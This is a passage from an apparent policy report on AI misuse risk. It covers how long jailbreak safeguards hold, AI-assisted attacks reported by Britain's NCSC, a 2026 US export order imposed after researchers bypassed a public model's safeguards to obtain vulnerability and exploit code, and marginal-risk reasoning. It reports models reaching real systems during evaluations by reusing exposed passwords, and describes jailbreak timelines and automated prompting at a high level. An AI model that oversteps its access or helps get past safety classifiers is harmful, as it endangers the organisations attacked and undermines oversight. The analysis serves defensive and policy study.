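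### Attacks on real systems

Models have broken into real systems as well as simulated ones, sometimes without anyone intending it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

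Developers also see some deliberate misuse on their own services. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between them, the accounts had used AI for all 14 kinds of tactic in a standard catalogue of attacks, from scouting a target to doing the final damage. The accounts are not a representative sample, because Anthropic chose ones it had enough detail to classify, and the total does not show how many of the attacks worked.

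The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's findings, says that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. A careful attacker can avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using an open-weight model or another provider, so Anthropic's data may understate what the most skilled attackers do.

The best evidence about attacks across many models comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations defend themselves. Its assessment changed quickly in autumn 2026. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the head of the NCSC warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts still had not seen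 a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had therefore probably begun around the time observers were still reporting no increase. An official who had treated the quiet summer as evidence of safety would have had to change course within a few months.

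The NCSC attributed the rise in AI-driven attacks largely to software that directs AI models through an attack. Security teams originally built such tools to test their own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API reseller sells access to a model hosted by someone else, so the user may never have dealt with the model's developer. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, Artex, which was reportedly used to breach the European Commission.

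The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about, with tools that gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more thorough, and the attackers' software kept going when a person would have tired. The software was also noisy, which makes it easier to detect, at least until somebody designs a quieter version. The NCSC judged that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

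This suggests that the models added fairly little to each attack. It is much weaker evidence that the total harm is small, because that also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose a gang succeeds against one target in 50. If it has time to try 50 companies a month, it breaks into one. If software lets it try 5,000 using the same techniques, it breaks into 100. Those companies could protect themselves, but they won't necessarily do so.

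The account also fits an earlier NCSC forecast for the period to 2027. The NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and expected these models to improve existing methods of attack instead of creating new ones. This makes the November judgement more credible, though the same agency made both assessments. The NCSC did not quantify the "marked rise" or name the models, so its judgement does not show how much any one public model contributed.

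### How long safeguards hold

AISI employs expert testers who try to get past models' safeguards, and they have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tested.

But jailbreaking models has become harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the time testers needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The two models it compared were released only six months apart, so developers can evidently make fast progress when they work on the problem.

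In spring 2026, AISI's testers needed about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

These figures are for the requests that developers work hardest to block. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's testers, gives a wider range. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours, while testers could get answers to some less protected kinds of request in about ten minutes. Safeguards can therefore provide very different levels of protection.

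Zhang and colleagues found more worrying signs among their novices. Of the participants who had models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers conclude that safeguards barely hindered dual-use work, but the figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. Some participants may never have triggered a safeguard, since there is little reason for a model to refuse ordinary questions about laboratory methods. The study also used models from 2025, which predate some of the improvements AISI measured.

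How much protection six hours provides depends on the attacker. It would probably deter a bored teenager. A criminal gang hoping for a large ransom could easily pay an expert for a day, and an intelligence service already employs such experts.

However, the time needed to find a jailbreak understates the difficulty that real attackers face. In one test described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a model refused a dangerous request until testers had sent it thousands of automated prompts. A criminal who tried this on a hosted model might lose the account long before getting an answer.

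### Help for novices and help for experts

A model that helps novices increases the number of people who can do serious harm, while one that helps experts lets people who are already dangerous do more harm or do it more often. Evidence about how much a model helps one group can be a poor guide to how much it helps the other.

In biology, people with some training may gain more from AI models than complete beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that users with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no sign that more experienced participants in their trial gained more from models when growing cells. But almost all the participants had little experience, so the trial was unlikely to detect such a difference.

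In hacking, the user may need to contribute much less. The models that got through Zero Energy worked without human help once AISI gave them a goal. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic found evidence of unskilled attackers working at the technical level of much more capable ones. Experts may still get more from the same models, because a skilled person can steer an agent when it gets stuck. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

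The evidence on hacking shows that a model on public sale can be harmful. GPT-6 Astra is on public sale, and its underlying model can take over a hardened network for a few hundred dollars. Safeguards keep most subscribers from using that ability, but AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and attackers are already causing damage with weaker models that have almost none. The NCSC's judgement that good security practice would stop nearly all of these attacks still supports the view that the danger is modest.

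The modest view has better support in biology. Models clearly improve novices' written answers, but the one large laboratory trial found at most a moderate effect on their practical work, even though classifiers were switched off and the novices had a fully equipped laboratory. This is a reason to doubt that the public models of 2025 made it easy for beginners to produce biological weapons. The trial isn't strong evidence about the models of late 2026, since no participants used them.

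The foreign buyer that export officials most want to exclude is often a state weapons programme, which has trained scientists, its own laboratories and plenty of time. None of these trials compared experts using models with experts working without them. If Boston undergraduates can't make a virus with a chatbot's help, that is weak evidence about how much the chatbot would help a team that has already made several.

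## The 2026 export order against a publicly released model

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model that anyone could use by subscribing. The department was worried about a foreign state with its own experts. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The controls, which lasted 18 days, are the best test so far of whether being on public sale protects a model from control.

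### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were two forms of one model. Fable 5 went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted cyber defenders. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, was a different model, though news reports often call all of them "Mythos". The government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to an unnamed person close to Anthropic cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

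Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The news reached the White House, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, telling it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

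Under these rules, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a bank clerk in London, a Canadian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute that evening, recorded the last reply just before 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026).

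Company staff and officials then met almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies on it, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

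The government first restored access to the version with fewer safeguards, presumably because it knew who would be using it. If officials had taken consumer availability as a sign of low risk, they would have started with Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that he gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or an appeal. The law firm isn't neutral, since it had represented a customer suing the government over the order, but the objection is fair because a developer can't tell from those terms what would get its next model switched off.

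### What each side made of the model's popularity

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ability shown in the report was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that defenders used it every day. If so, blocking Fable 5 did not keep that ability from attackers.

The company also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

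The figure of hundreds of millions probably refers to people who could have used Fable 5 rather than people who had, since the model had been on sale for three days. In either case, it measures how many customers a recall would inconvenience. That is a good reason to want strong evidence before a recall, but it isn't evidence that the model was safe. If anything, a bypass is worse when a model has many users.

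David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, saw the model's public release as part of the problem. He gave the fullest version of the government's side in a social media post on 13 June, which Mowshowitz reproduced and answered point by point. Sacks wrote that "Fable is Mythos with guardrails", so if the guardrails failed, the public would have a model whose hacking abilities Anthropic had called too dangerous for general sale. By his account, the administration asked the company to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He concluded that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

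Sacks no longer ran AI policy at the White House, and he presented the post as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. Other reports support parts of it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official also blamed the company's handling of the problem, calling it "recklessness". Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. It isn't clear exactly what officials asked for. Mowshowitz points out that a company can fix one bypass over a weekend, but it can't promise that nobody will find another.

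### Whether the bypass added anything

The main factual dispute was over how much more an attacker could do with the bypass than without it. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic later tested weaker models on the same problems and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

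The Kimi result is the most important one for an export official. If a Chinese model can do the same work, Chinese military intelligence could already get these particular results without the restricted model, so the order didn't block access to them.

However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a large financial interest in the result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its announcement doesn't give success rates or explain how much guidance the weaker models received, and a model can find a flaw much more easily when it has been pointed to the right part of a program. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, had asked the Commerce Department whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether officials had evaluated all of them against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent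 Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Even if the tests are right, they answer only part of Sacks's argument. They show that the output obtained through the gap in the safeguards was available elsewhere, but Sacks was worried that the same gap might also expose more dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it says the bypass reached only this safety margin. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. But Mowshowitz notes that, according to the model's documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute had achieved a substantial jailbreak and thought it was making progress towards a universal one. Officials who knew this in June had some reason to doubt that the safeguards would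 hold.

Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts were impressed by the protections whose weakness had apparently prompted the order, which is awkward for the department. But the public learned of CAISI's view from Anthropic, and CAISI may have formed it only after 12 June.

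As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, which makes the product slightly worse for honest customers.

### The powers that Lutnick used

An is-informed letter lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without a public rule or a period for comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

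Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code, part of the 2018 export control law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision before.

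The first provision fits the order badly because it concerns spies in a short list of countries, whereas the licence requirement covered all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

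The choice of provisions also helps explain why availability gave Fable 5 so little protection. Mass-market treatment relaxes controls that depend on an item's place on a control list. Section 744.22 depends on who might use the item and for what, so it can apply to an unlisted product. Proving that Fable 5 was a mass-market item therefore wouldn't have helped Anthropic. The 2018 law's exception for finished products wouldn't have helped either, because it still lets the Secretary require a licence.

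### Was Fable 5 "published"?

Only the exclusion for published software, in section 734.7 of the regulations, could have removed the model from BIS's jurisdiction entirely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the exclusion as covering widely disseminated software and calls it a plausible way out for Anthropic.

The rule's wording helps the company less than that description does, because subscribers to a hosted model have no copy to pass on. Anthropic also blocks access from inside China.

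Anthropic's argument for the exclusion would be stronger if the government claimed that answering a customer's question amounts to handing over the model. Anthropic could then reply that it had already given the same thing to any member of the public who bought a subscription, and the rule lists public subscriptions as an example of publication. The government would probably point to the block on China and the terms that customers accept. The exclusion is therefore a possible defence, but not the best one.

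### Is using a hosted model an export?

A better defence is that customers of a hosted model don't export anything. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"), but someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives only an answer.

BIS has supported this view for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that remote use of cloud software isn't an export when no technology or source code is transferred, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that authority. But legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove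 doubt, so the bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions.

One of the government's possible replies concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, so officials could argue that enough access amounts to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to ordinary programs. An engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably aren't a controlled release just because a rival could use them for distillation.

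Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also argue that some of the models' answers are themselves technology. The law defines technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This is the government's most promising argument, because the customer clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, not foreigners' access to harmless ones, such as help with a spreadsheet. To justify restricting both, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass. Lutnick also didn't identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help to make or use.

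The order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But enforcing it against them could have excluded some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguards.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Lutnick had restricted the "export" of the models, and if a conversation with Fable 5 isn't an export, Anthropic could have left the service running. But few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that theory, especially with 90 minutes to decide. Phillips-Robins also said export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

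### A lawsuit that ended early

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington, in a case that might have settled some of these questions. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company said it had instantly lost its main development tool and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

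Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted in the export control law. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law behind many US sanctions protects from control. The second argument had an obvious weakness, because Lutnick had cited provisions of export control law, which has no equivalent protection.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms. The court therefore never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

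BIS has since used chip controls to reach remote users. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule controls physical chips, it avoids the question of whether a conversation with a model crosses a border.

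### The critics

Security professionals objected because the order took a useful tool away from defenders. More than 80 of them, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter by 14 June, and nearly 150 had signed two days later. They wrote that Fable 5 had unusually strong safeguards and that many of them already used other models every day to search for flaws. A ban on finding flaws restricts defenders as well as attackers, and probably restricts defenders more because they obey the law. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief and the letter's organiser, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

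Many of the signers have an interest in keeping these products on sale because they buy and use them. But they also have to clean up after attacks, and they would have had good reason to support the order if they had thought it would prevent many of them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the order more broadly, arguing that nothing about the models was "so uniquely dangerous" as to need exceptional controls. It said that even if the models were modestly better than existing ones, rivals were catching up, and the government asked those rivals only to submit their models for voluntary testing. EFF wants any restriction to respond to an actual risk and to burden the public no more than necessary. It also sees the order as a return to the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when it argued in court that code is speech.

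The charge of unequal treatment is the strongest part of this criticism. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic had said could do the same work, stayed on sale throughout. The government and Anthropic were already on bad terms because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, though Sacks denied that it was connected to that dispute. However, officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, so they weren't worried only about Anthropic. They still treated OpenAI more gently, since they made a request before release rather than issuing an order afterwards.

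The speech argument is harder to assess. In the encryption cases, programmers wanted to publish their own code. Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells the use of them, which looks more like a service. A government lawyer could use President Clinton's 1996 reasoning to argue that the order was aimed at what the software does, not what it expresses.

Allies also complained. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A hospital in Lyon runs much of the same software as one in Ohio, so cutting off Europe does not make American systems safer if attackers learn from unpatched French ones.

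### The case for acting first

The government's supporters can concede much of this and still defend the decision. On 12 June, officials had a warning from a company that had invested billions in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. They knew that Anthropic had called similar abilities too dangerous for the public two months earlier, and that only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. They couldn't know whether the bypass would stay narrow. A China-linked group was also reportedly suspected of gaining access to Mythos, although Anthropic said that officials never raised this when discussing the Fable bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

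In that position, a temporary suspension is the cautious choice because the company can restore the model later, but nobody can take back an attack tool that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by an export lawyer (Loveless, 2026), finds the government's case persuasive for roughly this reason: officials stop the export first and argue about the technical merits later.

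The argument for suspension can hold even if a full bypass is unlikely. If, to use an invented figure for illustration, a full bypass in the wrong hands would do 100 times as much damage as taking the model offline for 18 days, and a suspension would prevent that damage, then the suspension is worthwhile whenever officials see more than a 1% chance of the narrow bypass growing into a full one in that time.

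But officials could say the same about almost any leading model. Testers keep finding ways past safeguards, so a threshold of 1% could take every such model offline, as Anthropic objected. To justify singling out Fable 5, the government needs to show that it could do more harm without its safeguards than its rivals could without theirs. It probably could do somewhat more, since Epoch AI had found even the earlier Mythos Preview a few months ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploit ability. Still, a lead of that size is a fairly weak reason to ban one model and not the other. The calculation also holds only if the suspension would prevent the damage, which it wouldn't if the attacker could use another model instead.

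Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that officials had based it on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call, and that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence application, doesn't need review by other departments. He may have had good evidence that he couldn't share, but the department never publicly explained what the bypass let an attacker do that GPT-5.5 didn't. Only Anthropic has published results on that question.

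The order also fits the danger poorly because it restricts access by nationality. If a criminal could get attack code out of Fable 5, the criminal's nationality would hardly matter. Read literally, Lutnick's letter cut off harmless foreign users but left American criminals free to use the model. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from its foreign customers.

### A consumer product that the seller could take back

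Critics of software export controls usually argue that the controls can't work. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, argued after the order that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as warehouses that inspectors can visit and serial numbers they can check. That argument fit boxed software well. In the 1990s, the government could forbid a company to ship more copies of an encryption program, but it couldn't collect the disks people already had.

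Anthropic's control over its own service was a more effective chokepoint for Fable 5 than any warehouse, and the company used it to withdraw the model from every customer in the world in a single evening. Anthropic could cut off everyone this way, but it had no way to separate foreigners from Americans. It also couldn't recall answers that customers had already saved.

The order also did not affect what people could do with other companies' products. On the morning of 13 June, when nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, anyone could still use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 and, if Anthropic's tests are right, find the same flaws.

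## When the same capability is already available elsewhere

If an attacker can get the same help from another model, keeping one model off the market achieves little. This version of the availability argument can hold even if the capability is harmful or the seller screened it poorly. For example, it can apply to a model that writes working attack code, provided attackers already have something as good. But the argument is easy to abuse, because a release can look trivial or serious depending on what one compares it with.

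### Marginal risk and the 2024 debate

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools (the *baseline*). Suppose attackers succeed in 3% of attempts with the tools they have now, and would succeed in 3.2% with a new model. The marginal risk is then 0.2 percentage points. An official deciding whether to block the model should mostly care about that increase, because blocking the model wouldn't remove the other 3%.

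The idea became prominent in AI policy in early 2024, during a dispute about whether developers should publish model weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that studies of the danger often left out the comparison. An open model can give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, for example, but so can Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

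1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. They added that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe. Some of the 25 authors worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the method doesn't always favour openness, as their two worked examples show.

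The researchers judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for this for years, and the researchers knew of no case of someone successfully using an open model to do it. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but once someone had adapted an open image model, people with no skill could use it to make them of a specific person.

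The reassuring judgement about software flaws came with stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both were reasonable in February 2024, but they are harder to rely on now that Britain's cyber security agency has seen attackers working faster and more cheaply with open models.

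Later in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar view. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider stepping in once marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. It admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

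### Two baselines in law

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, has a baseline in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers deaths or injuries to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The definition leaves out risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", provided the public can get it "from a source other than a foundation model". An analysis for the California Assembly gives this wording, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the same words from the enacted text. (A foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model.)

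The last few words mean that a developer can cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that a capability is already available. Ten companies with equally dangerous models therefore can't each justify their own by pointing to the others.

The exclusion also covers only information, and an agent that breaks into a company's network does more than provide information the way a hacking manual does. Even for information, lawyers could argue about what counts as "substantially similar form". The steps of a laboratory procedure might be scattered across 40 papers, while a model puts them in order and corrects the reader's mistakes. If people post a model's answers on a website, a developer might also claim that the website is a separate source.

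*California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It left published weights uncontrolled and exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. This made sense as a judgement about what could be controlled, since restricting a closed model does little good if anyone can download a better one.

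But the exempt level would have risen with every improvement in open models, wherever the developer was based. A Chinese company could have freed weaker American models from control by publishing a strong model, without anyone at BIS assessing what those weaker models could do. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how this would have worked. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

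### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers have put a similar comparison into their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case in which another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the baseline risk and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

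- it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism. The condition about staying more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because almost any safeguard meets it if the rival has none. The condition about overall risk is much more demanding, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company would revise the framework.

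Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

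The comparison can also lead to stronger safeguards, because Anthropic has made further commitments aimed at following the stricter recommendations when it is confident that its rivals are doing the same. The research group GovAI worried in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, though, GovAI preferred honesty about the constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't keep.

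Outsiders may not notice when a company weakens its promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts failed to identify 30% of material changes on a lenient reading, and 64% on a strict one. An AI system did the first round of coding, and nobody but the author checked it by hand, so these figures are rough. They also don't show that competition caused the weakening. But a regulator who waits for an announcement could miss a good deal. (Anthropic is a partial exception, since it has published marked-up copies of its recent revisions.)

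### Twelve small steps

The main trouble with marginal risk is that the baseline rises with each new model. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with the tools available in January, and each new model raises that chance by 10% over the previous one. The first model raises it from 1% to 1.1%, but after twelve releases it is about 3.1% (1% × 1.1^12).

| After release | Attacker's chance of success | Rise since the previous release | Rise since January |
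|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 3.14% | 10% | 214% |

A regulator who blocks any model that adds more than 20% to the risk would allow all 12 releases. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, their successes would rise from 100 to 314, and no single release would appear to have caused the increase. Twelve releases is not many when several large developers each release several models a year.

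*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that small increases can compound, and advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. It also recommends lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance, for open models well below the best closed ones.

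That recommendation reintroduces the moving baseline. Suppose an open model can help somebody attack a water company. This year it matches the best closed models and gets a standardised evaluation. Next year the closed models have improved, so a new open model with the same ability is classed as far below the frontier and gets a lighter review, although the water company may be no safer. Z.AI would benefit from this leniency whenever its models trail the leaders. However, the framework also says that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on access controls.

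If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can also truthfully say that its own release added no risk because the other model would have been available anyway, even though the two releases together added all of the new risk.

Whether availability elsewhere is a good excuse depends on who is deciding. Each company controls only its own model, but a government with authority over two companies can restrict both their models. The Chinese model therefore mattered most in Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with its rivals, because the US government could have restricted GPT-5.5 too. The legal test for foreign availability likewise counts only sources outside the United States.

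### Why not fix the baseline?

One remedy is to compare every model with the same set of tools. Anthropic does this for one of its thresholds, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses as its baseline the risk if there were no language models, which it estimates from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice.

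A fixed baseline reveals the tripling in the example. But suppose a thirteenth model comes out that is exactly as capable as the twelfth. It triples the attacker's chance of success compared with January's tools, so a regulator using the fixed baseline would block it. The attacker would then use the twelfth model and still succeed 3.14% of the time. Blocking the thirteenth model would protect nobody, while hurting its developer and customers and leaving the twelfth model's developer with one fewer competitor.

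A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure as it ages. Researchers can forbid a control group to use chatbots, but the websites the group consults may now contain chatbot-written text. Defences also change, so a model that would have done severe damage to the software of 2023 may do much less to software that defenders have since repaired. Somebody also has to choose the baseline year, and a company that chooses 2023 treats everything that year's models could do as normal.

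A regulator can use the two baselines for different decisions. Comparing a model with its best current substitute helps the regulator decide whether blocking it would do any good. The regulator can also compare the model with what was available in a fixed year to see how far the total danger has risen, which helps to decide whether everyone needs better defences or every developer needs stricter rules. In the example, the regulator should probably allow the thirteenth model but still be alarmed by the total rise in danger.

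### What counts as the same capability

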